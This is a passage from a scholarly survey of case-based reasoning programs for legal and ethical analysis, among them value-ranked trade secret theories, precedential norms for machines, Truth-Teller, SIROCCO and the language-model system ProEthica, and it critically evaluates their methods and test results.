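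For example, the plaintiff won *Televation* although its product could be reverse-engineered. One factor in the plaintiff's favour was that the defendant knew the information was confidential. Chorley and Bench-Capon assign this factor to the value of encouraging confidentiality agreements, and reverse engineering to the value of protecting legitimate competition. They use the decision to rank the first value above the second. This ranking implies that an agreement not to disclose outweighs the fact that competitors already know the secret.

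That conclusion is doubtful, since there may be little left to protect once competitors know a secret. In *Scientology*, another of the 32 cases, the plaintiff had an agreement, security measures and restrictions on outsiders, but competitors knew the information and the defendant won. Theories that used this ranking of values produced the wrong outcome when they gave every factor the full weight of its value. They produced the right outcome after Chorley and Bench-Capon borrowed IBP's distinction between knock-out, normal and weak factors.

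Chorley and Bench-Capon built three theories from 14 of the cases and tested them on the other 18. One theory took narrow rules from four precedents, and another used as few factors as possible. For the third, they ranked five values and then picked cases that supported the ranking. They tried each theory with only the factors used to build it, and again with all 26, placing the additional factors by their values alone. The table shows the range of errors and abstentions over four ways of comparing factors.

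| Theory | Failures in 18 cases, chosen factors | Failures in 18 cases, all factors |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow rules from four precedents | 3–8 | 4–6 |
| Fewest factors | 4–5 | 6–7 |
| Values ranked in advance | 5–6 | 3–4 |

Chorley and Bench-Capon take the improvement in the last row as evidence that values can be used to rank factors. But plaintiffs won 14 of the 18 test cases, so a program that always predicted a win for the plaintiff would have made four errors. Most of these theories did no better than that, and several did worse.

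The results looked much better when every factor in a case could add its weight to the total. These versions made between one and five errors on all 32 cases, but 14 of those cases had been used to build them. Chorley and Bench-Capon also arranged the factors for each value along a line from strongest to weakest, much like a dimension, and shifted them to find the best positions. The best of these versions made one error. Since they tuned the positions on the cases they were scoring, this shows that a system of values can fit past decisions, but not that it can decide new cases. A later program, AGATHA, searched for theories automatically and got up to 30 of the same 32 cases right.

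Al-Abdulkarim and colleagues raise two further problems. First, *stare decisis* requires courts to follow earlier decisions, but it does not clearly require them to follow the values that a researcher finds behind those decisions, and judges often don't mention any values. Second, a court may prefer a large gain for a lesser value to a small gain for a greater one. If so, a simple ranking of values is not enough. Five values allow at most 1,024 comparisons between sets of values, down from 67 million, but the number grows rapidly again once the size of each gain matters.

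Chorley and Bench-Capon, who are not lawyers, describe their choice of five values as closer to common sense than to legal analysis. Someone with different values could rank the same factors differently, so the method brings back some of the disagreement about theory that reasoning from cases was supposed to avoid.

### When the precedent was wrong

A consistent case base can contain mistakes. In the six-factor example, the case base would have been just as consistent if the first court had decided for the defendant. Later courts would then have had to find for every defendant with all three factors. Their agreement with the first decision would not be evidence that it was right, because they would have had no choice.

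Under *stare decisis*, lower courts must follow higher courts' decisions even when they think those decisions are mistaken. Lawyers accept this because it lets people plan around the law and makes the outcome depend less on which judge hears the case. A moral reasoner has less reason to follow a mistaken decision, since repeating a wrong answer about how to treat a patient does not make it right.

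Suppose that the court in *Goldberg* was wrong to protect information that the plaintiff had disclosed in a public forum. This is plausible because IBP treats public disclosure as a knock-out factor for the defendant. A later court could distinguish *Goldberg* if the new defendant had an additional factor in its favour, such as independent research. If the facts were the same, the court would have to follow *Goldberg* or overrule it.

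Overruling a decision can also create a problem. Without *Goldberg*, four of the 13 forced outcomes would become open because nothing else supports them, even if nobody thinks those four plaintiffs should have lost. Broad rules make both problems worse. In the small example, a mistaken decision would affect 28 disputes if it rested on deception alone, but only seven if it were read narrowly.

A court cannot decide which precedent to overrule by checking for consistency alone. If two precedents conflict, removing either one restores consistency, and if none conflict, there is no inconsistency to fix. The court therefore needs grounds from outside the case base, such as a judgment that the old ruling was unjust or that circumstances have changed. In *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), which ended the constitutional right to abortion, the majority called following precedent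 a norm but not an absolute command, as Caputo notes. The dissenters accused the majority of abandoning *stare decisis*. Both sides had the same precedents, and checking them for contradictions could not have settled the disagreement.

Real case bases also contain contradictions. If a court must keep the whole case base consistent, a single old conflict makes every new decision impermissible. Canavotto's *Precedential constraint derived from inconsistent case bases* develops a version of the reason model, first suggested by Horty, that avoids this problem. It requires a court only to avoid adding new conflicts, so the remaining precedents still bind the court despite the old ones. A program can then keep using a flawed case base, but someone still has to find the flaws.

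### Norms for machines

Canavotto and Horty have proposed using precedential constraint to give machines norms. *Piecemeal knowledge acquisition for computational normative reasoning* (Canavotto 2023) describes a robot childminder as a possible application. People decide particular cases as they come up instead of writing a complete set of rules in advance. The body of norms grows piece by piece, and several people can contribute to it.

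In a hypothetical case, a child with a mild fever has finished her homework and asks a robot to take her swimming. The robot asks one of her parents, who says no because of the fever, and it records that a fever outweighs finished homework. The next week, her brother asks in the same situation, and the other parent is inclined to say yes. The robot can point out that saying yes would contradict the first decision. The second parent can then accept the ranking or find a relevant difference, perhaps that the brother has a swimming lesson he can't take another time. The parents don't have to share a theory of child-rearing, but each has to respect the other's rulings.

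A robot of this kind could justify a decision by naming the precedent and the reason behind it. But it would have to recognise a fever and know that a fever counts against swimming, so someone must still supply the factors and specify which side each favours. It would also face many open cases at first, which it could refer to a parent unless a child needed an answer at once. Similar gaps appear in the moral principles that the program GenEth induces from agreed cases.

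A related project, AXAIS, aims to translate large collections of norms, such as traffic codes, into a form that AI systems can use. It also aims to derive complex norms from simple decisions, as lawyers do from cases. The logician Agata Ciabattoni leads the project with Horty and the AI researcher Cristinel Mateis, and the Viennese research fund WWTF supports it.

*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that uses the case-by-case method without the constraint of precedent. The system draws on Horty's work on reasons and separates moral reasoning from the pursuit of goals. One module works out which types of action are permissible, another picks the most effective action among them, and a guard blocks anything else. When the system acts wrongly, a "moral advisor", who may be a user or a committee of experts, corrects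 it by stating what it should have done and why.

Jahn and colleagues give the example of an AI therapist. If it continued an ordinary session after a patient hinted at self-harm, the advisor could reply that it should have assessed the risk, because the patient might be in danger. The system would add that reason to its theory and apply it to similar patients. The advisor gives feedback only when it finds something wrong, so the system learns only from its violations. Jahn and colleagues report two proof-of-concept implementations, one with reinforcement learning and one with a language model, but leave a full empirical evaluation for later.

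The advisor in GRACE has final authority and can revise earlier guidance, so correcting a mistake is easier than under *stare decisis*. But past corrections do not bind the advisor the way precedent binds a court. If the advisor is a committee and its membership changes, the new members can reverse earlier judgments without having to distinguish the earlier cases.

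## Truth-Teller: comparing dilemmas about honesty

Truth-Teller is a program that compares two dilemmas about whether to tell the truth and prints a short analysis of their similarities and differences. Bruce McLaren and Kevin Ashley built it at the University of Pittsburgh in the mid-1990s, while CATO was under development there. Their paper *Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in TRUTH-TELLER* (1995) describes how the program works and how five professional ethicists graded its output.

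HYPO, CATO and IBP could draw on court decisions, but ethics has no courts whose answers everyone must accept. McLaren's later *Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning* (2011) lists other reasons why moral reasoning is hard to program: ethical principles are too abstract to apply by deduction, philosophers do not agree on a theory, and each theory needs simplifying assumptions before a computer can use it. Truth-Teller avoids choosing a theory by comparing cases, but it also takes account of the reasons and principles behind them.

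People find it hard to combine a broad principle, such as honesty toward those who depend on you, with the details of a particular case, such as who will suffer and what else the person could do. McLaren and Ashley cite psychological research, including Carol Gilligan's, as evidence that people vary in how well they consider such details when they apply a principle.

### Strong's five steps

McLaren and Ashley took their model of moral reasoning from medical ethics, where casuistry was being revived. In 1988 the medical ethicist Carson Strong published a procedure for someone facing a moral problem:

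1. Identify the middle-level principles that bear on the situation, and the duties that come with people's roles.
2. Identify the possible courses of action.
3. Identify the morally relevant ways in which cases of this type can differ.
4. For each course of action, find a paradigm case, real or invented, in which it would be justified, and the principle that justifies it there.
5. Compare the problem with the paradigm cases and determine which it is closest to.

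One of Truth-Teller's dilemmas concerns Victor, a young lawyer who runs his own business. A client needs a complex legal transaction of a kind that Victor has never handled. Should Victor tell the client about his inexperience?

Someone using Strong's procedure might start with the principle that people should be able to make informed choices about the services they buy, and with a lawyer's duty to clients. Victor can speak up or keep quiet. Such cases differ in how much the client could lose and how far the work exceeds the professional's experience. A paradigm for speaking up might be a surgeon about to attempt a dangerous operation for the first time, and one for keeping quiet might be a lawyer who has drafted many complicated wills and is now drafting a simple one for a new type of client. Victor seems closer to the surgeon because his transaction is complex.

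McLaren and Ashley built Truth-Teller to make the kind of comparison that the fifth step of this procedure requires, and they leave the other four steps to people. The program cannot complete even the fifth step alone, because that step involves comparing the problem with at least two paradigms and judging which is closer. Truth-Teller compares one pair of cases at a time and has no overall measure of how close they are.

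### How the program represents a dilemma

A person first has to encode each dilemma as a network of actors, relationships, actions and reasons. The actors are the person deciding whether to tell the truth, the person who would hear it, and anyone else the decision affects. In the dilemma that McLaren and Ashley compare with Victor's, Terry coaches a Little League team and discovers halfway through the season that the star player, Sammie, is three months over the age limit. Terry has to decide whether to tell the league authority, and the decision would also affect Sammie, Sammie's teammates and the players on other teams.

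The program distinguishes about 80 kinds of relationship, including family, commercial and acquaintance relationships. It groups them under broader types, such as high trust, minimal trust or authority. From these it can infer that a client's reason to rely on a lawyer is stronger than a player's reason to rely on another team's coach.

Every dilemma has at least two possible actions, telling the truth and some way of not telling it, such as lying or keeping silent. Some have a further option. In one dilemma, Rick's father is having an affair that Rick's mother does not know about, and Rick could talk to his father before deciding whether to tell her.

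McLaren and Ashley arranged the reasons that support actions in a hierarchy under four headings from the philosopher Sissela Bok's book *Lying*: fairness, veracity, producing benefit and avoiding harm. Each reason also has three attributes: its criticality, which is how serious the consequences are; whether it is altruistic, meaning that it benefits someone other than the person deciding; and whether it is principled, meaning that an ethical principle supports it. The hierarchy includes selfish reasons because McLaren and Ashley wanted the program to distinguish them from selfless ones.

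The table lists the reasons in the two dilemmas.

| Dilemma | Action | Reason | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victor | Tell the client | Client's right to information before buying a service | Client |
| Victor | Tell the client | Client's right to know about professional inexperience | Client |
| Victor | Tell the client | Avoiding some unknown future harm | Client |
| Victor | Tell the client | Goodwill that may pay off later | Victor |
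| Victor | Keep silent | Financial gain | Victor |
| Victor | Keep silent | Professional status | Victor |
| Terry | Tell the league | Setting children an example of honesty | Players on all the teams |
| Terry | Tell the league | Enforcing the rules of the game | Players on other teams |
| Terry | Keep silent | Competitive advantage | Terry, Sammie and teammates |
| Terry | Keep silent | Avoiding emotional distress | Sammie |

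A CATO factor always favours the same side, but one of Bok's headings can favour either side. Avoiding harm, for example, is a reason for Victor to speak up and for Terry to keep quiet, because the harm falls on different people.

### Victor and Terry

Truth-Teller compares the two dilemmas in four phases. The first, alignment, matches the reasons in one case with those in the other. Victor's client has rights to information, while the players on other teams have an interest in the rules of the game. The program matches these different reasons because both come under fairness. It also matches Victor's money and status with Terry's competitive advantage, because both come under producing benefit. Terry's wish to set an example for children has no counterpart in Victor's case, so the program labels it a distinction.

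The qualification phase works out how strong each reason is. The table shows how the program describes two of the reasons it matched under fairness.

| | Victor: client's right to know about inexperience | Terry: enforcing the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Expected duty | High | Average |
| Expected trust | High | Average |
| Criticality | Average | Average |
| Principled | Yes | Yes |
| Altruistic | Yes | Yes |

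One reason is stronger than another if it has higher criticality, or if it is ahead on at least one of duty, trust, altruism and principle and behind on none. Victor's reason is ahead on duty and trust and level on everything else, so fairness counts as stronger in his case. Like HYPO's subset rule for precedents, this rule needs no weights. It leaves two reasons unranked if, for instance, one involves more trust and only the other is altruistic.

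As written, the rule also allows two reasons to each be stronger than the other, if one has more critical consequences and the other involves more trust. McLaren and Ashley presumably meant to compare trust only when the consequences are equally critical.

In the same phase, the program compares the reasons for telling the truth as a group. Ethical principles support both of Terry's reasons, but no principle supports Victor's hope of earning goodwill. The program therefore labels telling the truth as fully principled only in Terry's case.

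Marshaling, the third phase, selects what to put in the analysis. The program first classifies the comparison, because a useful analysis needs different material when the two dilemmas are similar than when they are unrelated.

| What the program finds | Classification |
|---|---|
| Reasons match both for telling the truth and for not telling it | Comparable dilemmas |
| Possible consequences are similarly critical | Comparable dilemmas |
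| Reasons match for only one of the two actions | Comparable reasons |
| No reasons for the same action match | Incomparable dilemmas |
| Possible consequences differ in how critical they are | Incomparable dilemmas |

Victor's and Terry's dilemmas are comparable because the two men have matching reasons on both sides. Truth-Teller first lists the similarities, then gives points for arguing that one of them has the stronger case for telling the truth. Fairness appears in both parts because both men have this general reason, but it is stronger for Victor.

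The last phase, interpretation, turns this material into English. For each classification, the program follows a different path through a network of sentence patterns. The resulting prose is stiff, but readers without technical training can follow it.

The program prints one argument that Victor has the stronger case for telling the truth: fairness matters more for him because his client relies on him more. It then prints four arguments for Terry:

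- Telling the truth would set an example of honesty for children.
- The benefit of keeping silent is weaker, because the competitive advantage is probably small.
- All of Terry's reasons for telling the truth are principled, while Victor's are not.
- All of Terry's reasons for telling the truth are altruistic, while Victor also has a selfish one.

This is a sensible comparison of two superficially different situations. However, the last two arguments for Terry both depend on Victor's hope of earning goodwill. Without it, all of Victor's reasons for speaking up would be principled and altruistic, and both arguments would disappear. An extra reason for Victor to tell the truth therefore makes his case for doing so look weaker. A selfish motive may affect what we think of Victor, but it does not weaken the client's claim to the information. The theorists of precedential constraint assumed that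 a factor favoring one side never weakens that side's case.

The analysis also omits two reasons the program had been given. Victor might spare his client some future harm by telling the truth, while Terry would upset Sammie by reporting the player's age. Both reasons support the claim that Victor has the stronger case for telling the truth, and including them would have given the analysis three arguments for Victor instead of one.

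### Victor and Josh

McLaren and Ashley also compare Victor's dilemma with a more dangerous one. Josh meets a man he recognises from the newspaper as a murderer on the run. The man has killed two of his three ex-wives. The third, Judy, is Josh's neighbour, and the man asks where she lives. Josh must decide whether to tell him.

Truth-Teller classifies these dilemmas as incomparable because a life is at stake in only one of them. Its output begins with that difference and gives the danger to Judy's life and the distress her murder would cause her family as Josh's two reasons for not telling the truth. It then lists all six of Victor's reasons as far less critical. This time its output includes no argument about who has the stronger case for telling the truth.

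Josh's dilemma is close to a paradigm of justified deception, although Immanuel Kant held that one must not lie even to a murderer looking for a victim. Someone following Strong's fourth step could choose it as the paradigm for withholding the truth. The program would then add little to the fifth step beyond a warning that the cases are too different. That warning is useful for Victor, since Josh's good reason to deceive a murderer does not justify keeping information from a client. But clear paradigms often involve extreme stakes, so the program may not make some of the comparisons a casuist would want.

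### How five ethicists graded it

McLaren and Ashley had five ethicists grade the program's comparisons of 20 randomly selected pairs of cases. They mixed in two comparisons by people, one by a graduate student in medical ethics and one by a law professor. The ethicists knew that some of the texts came from people and some from a program, but not which or how many.

The ethicists graded each text from 1 to 10, with 10 the best, on how reasonable and sophisticated it was, how comprehensive and deep it was, and how sensitive it was to context. McLaren and Ashley asked them to grade the texts as they would short answers by undergraduates, and to ignore clumsy wording unless it seriously damaged the substance.

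In a second test, the ethicists read five comparisons of Victor's dilemma with different cases, including Terry's and Josh's, and gave one set of scores to all five together. The test was meant to show whether the program changed its analysis of Victor's dilemma to suit the case it was compared with.

| Texts | Reasonableness | Completeness | Sensitivity to context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program, 20 random pairs | 6.3 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
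| People, two pairs | 8.2 | 7.7 | 7.8 |
| Program, five comparisons with Victor | 6.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |

The two texts written by people scored 1.5 to 1.9 points higher on average than the program's. One of them was the best of all 22, with scores of 9, 8.8 and 8.8. The averages imply that the other scored only about 7.4, 6.6 and 6.8, and two of the program's texts beat it on all three qualities.

McLaren and Ashley were encouraged that the program had sometimes outscored someone with postgraduate training. They acknowledged, though, that two human texts were too few for a proper comparison and that the people and the program wrote about different pairs. The program's best texts may have scored well partly because their pairs were easier to discuss. They thought it was too early for a stricter experiment, since they mainly wanted to find out whether the design was sound and how to improve it.

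The program's scores are also hard to interpret because the test had no low benchmark, such as a comparison that only listed the facts of each case. The graders could probably recognise many of the program's texts, because its sentences follow fixed patterns. In the Victor and Terry analysis, for example, people repeatedly "have the reason to" do something. Some of the gap between the program and the people could therefore come from the graders' attitudes to computers or to awkward prose.

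Some of the graders had ties to the project. McLaren and Ashley thank five people for taking part, including Strong, whose procedure had helped inspire the project, and Matt Keefer, who published *Ethical Reasoning Strategies and Their Relation to Case-Based Instruction* with Ashley the next year. Strong was well qualified to judge whether the program made the comparisons his method requires, but an ethicist who rejected casuistry might have graded it differently.

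Sensitivity to context, the program's lowest score in the first test, was its highest in the second. McLaren and Ashley suggest that the ethicists understood what the program was meant to do once they saw it treat one case in several ways. That is plausible, but the Victor comparisons may simply have been better than the random ones, and the whole result comes from five people grading one set of texts.

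The ethicists' comments reveal more about the program's weaknesses than the scores do. Several objected that it never considered hypothetical variations. It treats the facts of each dilemma as fixed, whereas an ethicist might ask whether Victor could bring in an experienced colleague, or whether the client had already asked about his record. HYPO could vary a case in this way, and McLaren and Ashley considered borrowing its method. They expected hypotheticals to also require a more detailed representation of actors, actions and reasons.

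The ethicists also tended to question the program's more abstract matches. One disliked its grouping of professional status with financial gain under "producing benefit". McLaren and Ashley acknowledge that a narrower heading, such as "selfish job benefits", might have been better. They also wondered whether people comparing dilemmas usually look for reasons that match exactly. The ethicists' objection matters because only abstract matches connect the lawyer with the coach. The hierarchy has just four headings at the top, so many unrelated dilemmas will share one, and sharing one may not make them very similar.

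### What people had to supply

McLaren and Ashley concluded that the program's comparisons were mostly reasonable, though not as good as people's. That is a fair reading of the scores, but people had done much of the moral thinking before the program began. Victor's dilemma takes three sentences to state, and none of them mentions goodwill, professional status or a right to information. Someone had to recognise that these considerations mattered, decide which action each one supported and place it under a heading.

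Small changes to this encoding can change the analysis. The program rates a coach's duty to players on other teams as average, but a league might expect its coaches to look after every child who plays. If the program rated Terry's duty and trust as high, his fairness reason would be as strong as Victor's, removing the only argument for Victor. The description of Victor's case also doesn't specify what the client could lose. If the client could lose a home because of a mistake, an encoder might rate the consequences as critical, and the program might not compare Victor with Terry.

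People also chose which dilemmas to compare. In the main test they drew them at random, which sampled the program's work fairly but is not a good way to find a helpful case. In casuistry, resolving a dilemma can depend largely on choosing a good paradigm case. Victor's dilemma looks different when compared with a surgeon's first dangerous operation than when compared with an experienced lawyer's simple will. Truth-Teller cannot find either case or judge which is the better comparison.

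The program also does not recommend what Victor or Terry should do. It prints arguments that Victor has the stronger case for telling the truth and arguments that Terry does, but it does not weigh them. Even a clear result would not show what either should do, because the representation of a dilemma does not include an answer. If Victor had a stronger case than Terry in every respect, both might still be justified in keeping quiet. The comparison would guide Victor only if people had already agreed that Terry should tell the league, because Victor should then tell the truth a fortiori.

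McLaren did not want a program to issue moral verdicts, so he would not have counted this as a failure. The machine-ethics scholar Wendell Wallach (2007) likewise describes Truth-Teller as doing some of the work of a lawyer or researcher without making a recommendation. McLaren's next program, SIROCCO, searches a database for cases similar to a new one, a task people must do themselves when using Truth-Teller. Wallach suggests that the two could work together, with SIROCCO finding a case and Truth-Teller comparing it with the problem, but the programs represent cases differently and cannot exchange them directly.

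## SIROCCO: retrieving engineering ethics cases and codes

SIROCCO (System for Intelligent Retrieval of Operationalized Cases and Codes) takes a description of an ethical problem in engineering and suggests which provisions of the profession's code and which past cases are relevant. Bruce McLaren and Kevin Ashley built it after Truth-Teller. *Case Representation, Acquisition, and Retrieval in SIROCCO* (McLaren and Ashley, 1999) describes its intended users as engineers and students who have to analyse a new case.

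Engineering ethics has a large published collection of cases that a professional board has decided. A program can therefore search it for a useful comparison and return that case with the board's ruling, whereas Truth-Teller's users had to choose the comparison themselves.

### The code and the board

The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) is an American body with a code of ethics for engineers. In 1954 it created a Board of Ethical Review to give expert opinions on how the code applies to specific circumstances. The board has seven members, all licensed engineers appointed by the society's president, and has issued more than 650 opinions.

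The code opens with broad duties, such as the duty to hold paramount the safety, health and welfare of the public and the duty to work only in areas of one's competence. These duties are as open-textured as anything in trade secret law. The phrase "areas of their competence" does not determine whether an engineer who learned a design program last month may sign the drawings it produces.

The board's opinions supply the missing detail. In one early case, No. 67-1, the engineer John Doe worked for a county, sat on its planning board and did private consulting. As a consultant, he prepared plans for a housing subdivision. As county engineer, he recommended that the planning board approve them, and as a member of that board he voted for them. According to a later opinion published by NSPE, NSPE's board ruled this unethical because Doe's activities directly conflicted with the code.

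Opinions can also limit a provision, which clarifies what the code forbids. An NSPE opinion on engineers who are paid only if a project goes ahead recounts the ruling in Case 77-4 that such an engineer may not write the report used to decide whether the project is feasible, presumably because the engineer would profit from a favourable report. But the board added that nothing in the code's specific language bars a "purely speculative contract", so engineers may take a chance on being paid.

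The board may ask different questions about different facts in a single opinion. NSPE reports that, in a case about an engineer who used artificial intelligence, the board asked separately about a report the engineer had checked thoroughly and design documents the engineer had reviewed only at a high level. It also asked whether the engineer had to tell the client about the AI. Separate questions let the board apply the code to how thoroughly the engineer checked the work, and not just to the use of AI.

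### Principles defined by their cases

McLaren and Ashley studied hundreds of professional ethics opinions before building SIROCCO. In *Assessing Relevance with Extensionally Defined Principles and Cases* (2000), they observed that experts often explain their decisions by citing general principles, although in some field​s it is nearly impossible to define those principles intensionally, in a form that anyone could apply by deduction. They hypothesised that the explanations define the principles extensionally over time. Each opinion connects a principle to particular facts, and as these connections accumulate, they show what the principle means in practice. McLaren and Ashley call this operationalizing the principle.

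The rulings on Doe and on speculative contracts illustrate the idea. The code's language about conflicts of interest is abstract, but Case 67-1 gives it at least one definite application: an engineer should not design something privately and then recommend it for public approval. Further cases add applications and exceptions.

A program can test this hypothesis. If the connections between principles and facts carry information about meaning, a program that has them should be better at finding the principles relevant to a new case. McLaren and Ashley only needed to show that the board's past connections help to predict its later ones, not that the board was right about engineering ethics.

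An extensional definition can also become outdated when the code it interprets changes. NSPE warns on its *Board of Ethical Review Cases* page that opinions from before 1980 may no longer be valid, because the code and the law have changed. Yet later opinions discuss Cases 67-1 and 77-4, which are both from before 1980. A program that treats every stored opinion alike could suggest a ruling based on a provision that no longer exists. Berman and Hafner similarly criticized HYPO's undated precedents. The problem is easier to fix for NSPE opinions than in common law, since the date and the version of the code are recorded, but someone has to check whether the old reasoning still holds under the new wording.

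### Writing a case down

A person has to restate each case for SIROCCO as a chronological list of facts in a restricted language, because the program cannot process the text of an opinion. McLaren and Ashley call this language "limited but expressive", meaning it must cover a wide range of ethics cases while leaving few ways to state the same thing.

Those two aims conflict. If people can choose their own wording, one might write that an engineer "kept quiet about" a defect and another that the engineer "failed to report" it, and a simple program would miss the match. If they must choose from too few phrases, their descriptions might not distinguish an engineer who forgot to report the defect from one who hid it. The trade secret programs had the same difficulty. In the *Lemonade* case, for example, two groups of researchers disagreed about whether the products were identical.

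McLaren and Ashley built a web tool for entering cases, partly to make the descriptions more consistent, though a tool that standardises phrasing cannot ensure that people notice the same facts. They also tested how SIROCCO's first search stage responds to small variations in the description of a case. Such variations matter in practice because an engineer describing a new problem will not phrase it exactly as a trained coder would.

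A chronological list preserves the order of events, which CATO's factors discard. In engineering ethics, that order can change the judgment. For example, warning a client about a weak beam before construction is very different from mentioning it after the collapse.

### From facts to suggestions

SIROCCO searches in two stages. It first quickly compares the facts in the new case with those in every stored case, then examines the most promising candidates more closely by structural mapping. Structural mapping pairs the people, objects and events in one case with those in another so that the relations between them also correspond.

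Applying the closer comparison to every case would be slow. If two cases have five facts each, their facts can be matched one-to-one in 120 ways, and with ten facts each, in more than 3.6 million. Search methods can skip most of these matchings, but a rough filter still saves a lot of computation. However, a good precedent that fails the filter never reaches the second stage.

This simplified example is in plain English, and only Case 67-1 is real. A town's engineer takes private work at weekends and designs a pumping station for a developer. Two months later, while acting for the town, the engineer recommends that it accept the design. The question is whether the recommendation was ethical.

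Suppose the stored cases include Doe's and two others. In one, a consultant prepares plans, and a county engineer with no connection to the consultant recommends approving them. In the other, a county engineer recommends approving a developer's plans, then leaves the county and prepares plans for the developer's next project.

| Stored case | Someone prepares plans | Someone recommends approval | Same person does both | Plans come first |
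|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 67-1 (Doe) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Independent county engineer | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| County engineer who changes jobs | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

A quick count of shared facts would rate the three cases about equally, since each contains a set of plans and a recommendation. Structural mapping separates them because only Doe's case has one person who prepares the plans and then recommends them, as the town's engineer did. The case of the independent engineer looks similar but describes how the work should be done.

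The connections between provisions and facts then help SIROCCO choose which provisions of the code to suggest. For example, the opinion on Doe might have cited a provision on advertising as well as the one on conflicts of interest, because he had mentioned his county post in a brochure. If the record only listed the provisions cited, SIROCCO would suggest both for the town's engineer. If the record tied the advertising provision to the brochure, SIROCCO would suggest only the provision on conflicts of interest, because the new case has no brochure.

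Doe also voted for his own plans, and the town's engineer did not. The engineer could try to distinguish the case on that ground, and the board could reply that the recommendation was bad enough by itself. The search finds the right case, but people would still have to resolve that argument.

### Knowing when to suggest nothing

When a new case resembles nothing in the case base, the search still ranks one stored case above the others, and a user may mistake it for a good match. McLaren and Ashley (2001) argue in *Helping a CBR Program Know What It Knows* that a case-based program must assess whether even its most relevant cases are similar enough to justify giving advice.

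McLaren and Ashley concluded from experiments that SIROCCO would sometimes do better to report that it lacked the knowledge to suggest codes and cases. They added three rules for deciding when it should do so, each using deeper knowledge of how the matching works than the one before. The rules improved the program's advice overall.

HYPO's rule of ignoring any case without a shared dimension would not help SIROCCO much, because most engineering cases share something, such as an engineer who works for a client. SIROCCO therefore has to determine how much similarity is enough. Returning no suggestions also carries a risk, because an engineer might conclude that the code does not cover the problem when the board may not have considered one like it yet.

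### How well it retrieved what the board cited

The main experiments measured how far SIROCCO's suggestions overlapped with the provisions and cases the board had cited. Such a measure has to balance missed citations against wrong suggestions. If the board cited four provisions and a program suggests eight, two of them correct, it has found half of what the board used, but three quarters of its suggestions are wrong by this standard. A longer list includes more of the board's citations but also gives the user more irrelevant suggestions to read.

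McLaren and Ashley compared SIROCCO with other methods, including a version of SIROCCO without the operationalization information and a program that searched the full text of the opinions. They report that SIROCCO predicted relevant principles and cases more accurately than the methods that lacked this information.

The comparison with the stripped version is the better test of their hypothesis. Both versions have the same cases in the same language, so the connections between principles and facts are the most likely explanation for the difference. The comparison with full-text search is more useful for judging whether the method is worth the effort. Full-text search doesn't require anyone to restate hundreds of opinions as lists of facts, and a modest improvement might not justify that work.

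Both results show only that SIROCCO outperformed a weaker version of itself and an ordinary search engine. It could do so and still miss much of what the board cites, so an engineer cannot assume from these results that its list is complete.

The board's citations are also an imperfect standard. Seven people writing an opinion cite the cases they remember or find, and they have no reason to list every relevant one. If SIROCCO suggested a good precedent that the board had overlooked, the test would count it as a mistake and understate the program's performance. A program can also inflate its score by suggesting the duty to protect the public every time, if a board cites that duty in a large share of its opinions. An independent panel could judge each suggestion on its merits, though that would take far more time than checking it against a list.

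The evaluation of IBP's forecasts had a similar limitation, since it measured their agreement with courts. But a wrong forecast could lead IBP's user to lose a lawsuit, while an engineer can read an irrelevant case from SIROCCO and ignore it. Omissions are the more serious error for a program like SIROCCO, because the engineer will not know what is missing.

### Language models and the board's opinions

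Christopher Rauch and Rosina Weber at Drexel University have applied language models to the same material. Their system, ProEthica, builds on McLaren's idea of defining principles through the board's decisions. In *ProEthica* (2026), they use a language model to extract nine kinds of component from the text of a case. An ontology, here a formal set of concepts and their definitions, limits what the model may extract, and a person reviews the results.

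They illustrate the process with the board's Case 24-2, on the use of artificial intelligence in engineering practice. The model makes three passes through the case, each building on the last. The table gives the number of items it found and an example of each kind.

| Pass | Component | Items | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Roles | 4 | Engineer |
| 1 | States | 16 | Engineer lacks competence in AI |
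| 1 | Resources | 29 | A provision of the code |
| 2 | Principles | 18 | Hold public safety paramount |
| 2 | Obligations | 18 | Verify designs generated by AI |
| 2 | Constraints | 18 | Cannot certify work beyond one's competence |
| 2 | Capabilities | 20 | Can hire specialists |
| 3 | Events | 3 | Client requests an AI design |
| 3 | Actions | 7 | Uses AI without verification |

The items add up to 133, one fewer than the total Rauch and Weber give. The third pass also records 12 time relations and six causal chains. During the review, the user edited five definitions, approved three new classes of item and adjusted one causal chain.

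ProEthica then identifies conflicts, such as between delivering on time and validating the design. It maps six actions the engineer took and five alternatives, including hiring a specialist and declining the project. Finally, it arranges the case as an interactive timeline with links to the code and a comparison with 23 similar precedents.

This is much more detailed than a short list of facts, and a language model can produce it without anyone learning a special notation. But some of the items are judgments, such as "Uses AI without verification." The facts appear to be those of the board's AI opinion described above, in which the engineer reviewed the design documents at a high level, and the item describes that conduct more harshly. A committee that started from this item would have settled part of its question before discussing it, and a user approving 133 items may not question this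 one.

For retrieval, ProEthica converts each component separately into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. In *Component-Aware Case Retrieval for Professional Ethics with Ontology-Constrained LLM Extraction*, Rauch and Weber (2027) explain that comparing components rather than whole texts lets users see which items made two cases similar and search for cases with analogous roles but different actions. Plain text search is unlikely to find such relationships, and an ordinary similarity score doesn't show which aspects of the cases match.

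Tests of the system covered 119 cases, less than a fifth of the board's opinions. Methods that used the structured components found the precedents cited by the board three to eight times as often as random selection did, and they outperformed embeddings of the opinions' sections.

How useful that is depends on how many cases the system suggests. Ten cases chosen at random from the other 118 would include any given precedent about 8 percent of the time. At three to eight times that rate, a system that suggested ten cases would find between a quarter and two thirds of the cited cases, which would make it a useful research assistant. If it suggested only one, it would find between about 3 and 7 percent, too few to be useful.

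A published opinion also contains the board's analysis, which a new problem lacks. A realistic test therefore has to exclude that analysis from the program's input. Otherwise the program could benefit from the wording of the board's comparisons between the case and the precedents the program is supposed to find.

Rauch (2026), in *A case-based methodology for computational support of professional ethics evaluation*, adds a user study in which evaluators with engineering training judged each of ProEthica's five views of a case helpful for analysing it. This is encouraging for a tool meant to support deliberation, but people can find a clear presentation helpful even when it leaves something out. The next thing to measure is whether committees notice more relevant considerations with ProEthica than without it.

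### Teaching with cases

McLaren planned to use one of the two earlier programs as the basis for an intelligent tutor for ethics. CATO had already shown that students could use a program to practise comparing cases. A tutor has less need to give a verdict than a decision-maker does, and if it gave one, students could copy it without learning to find the relevant facts.

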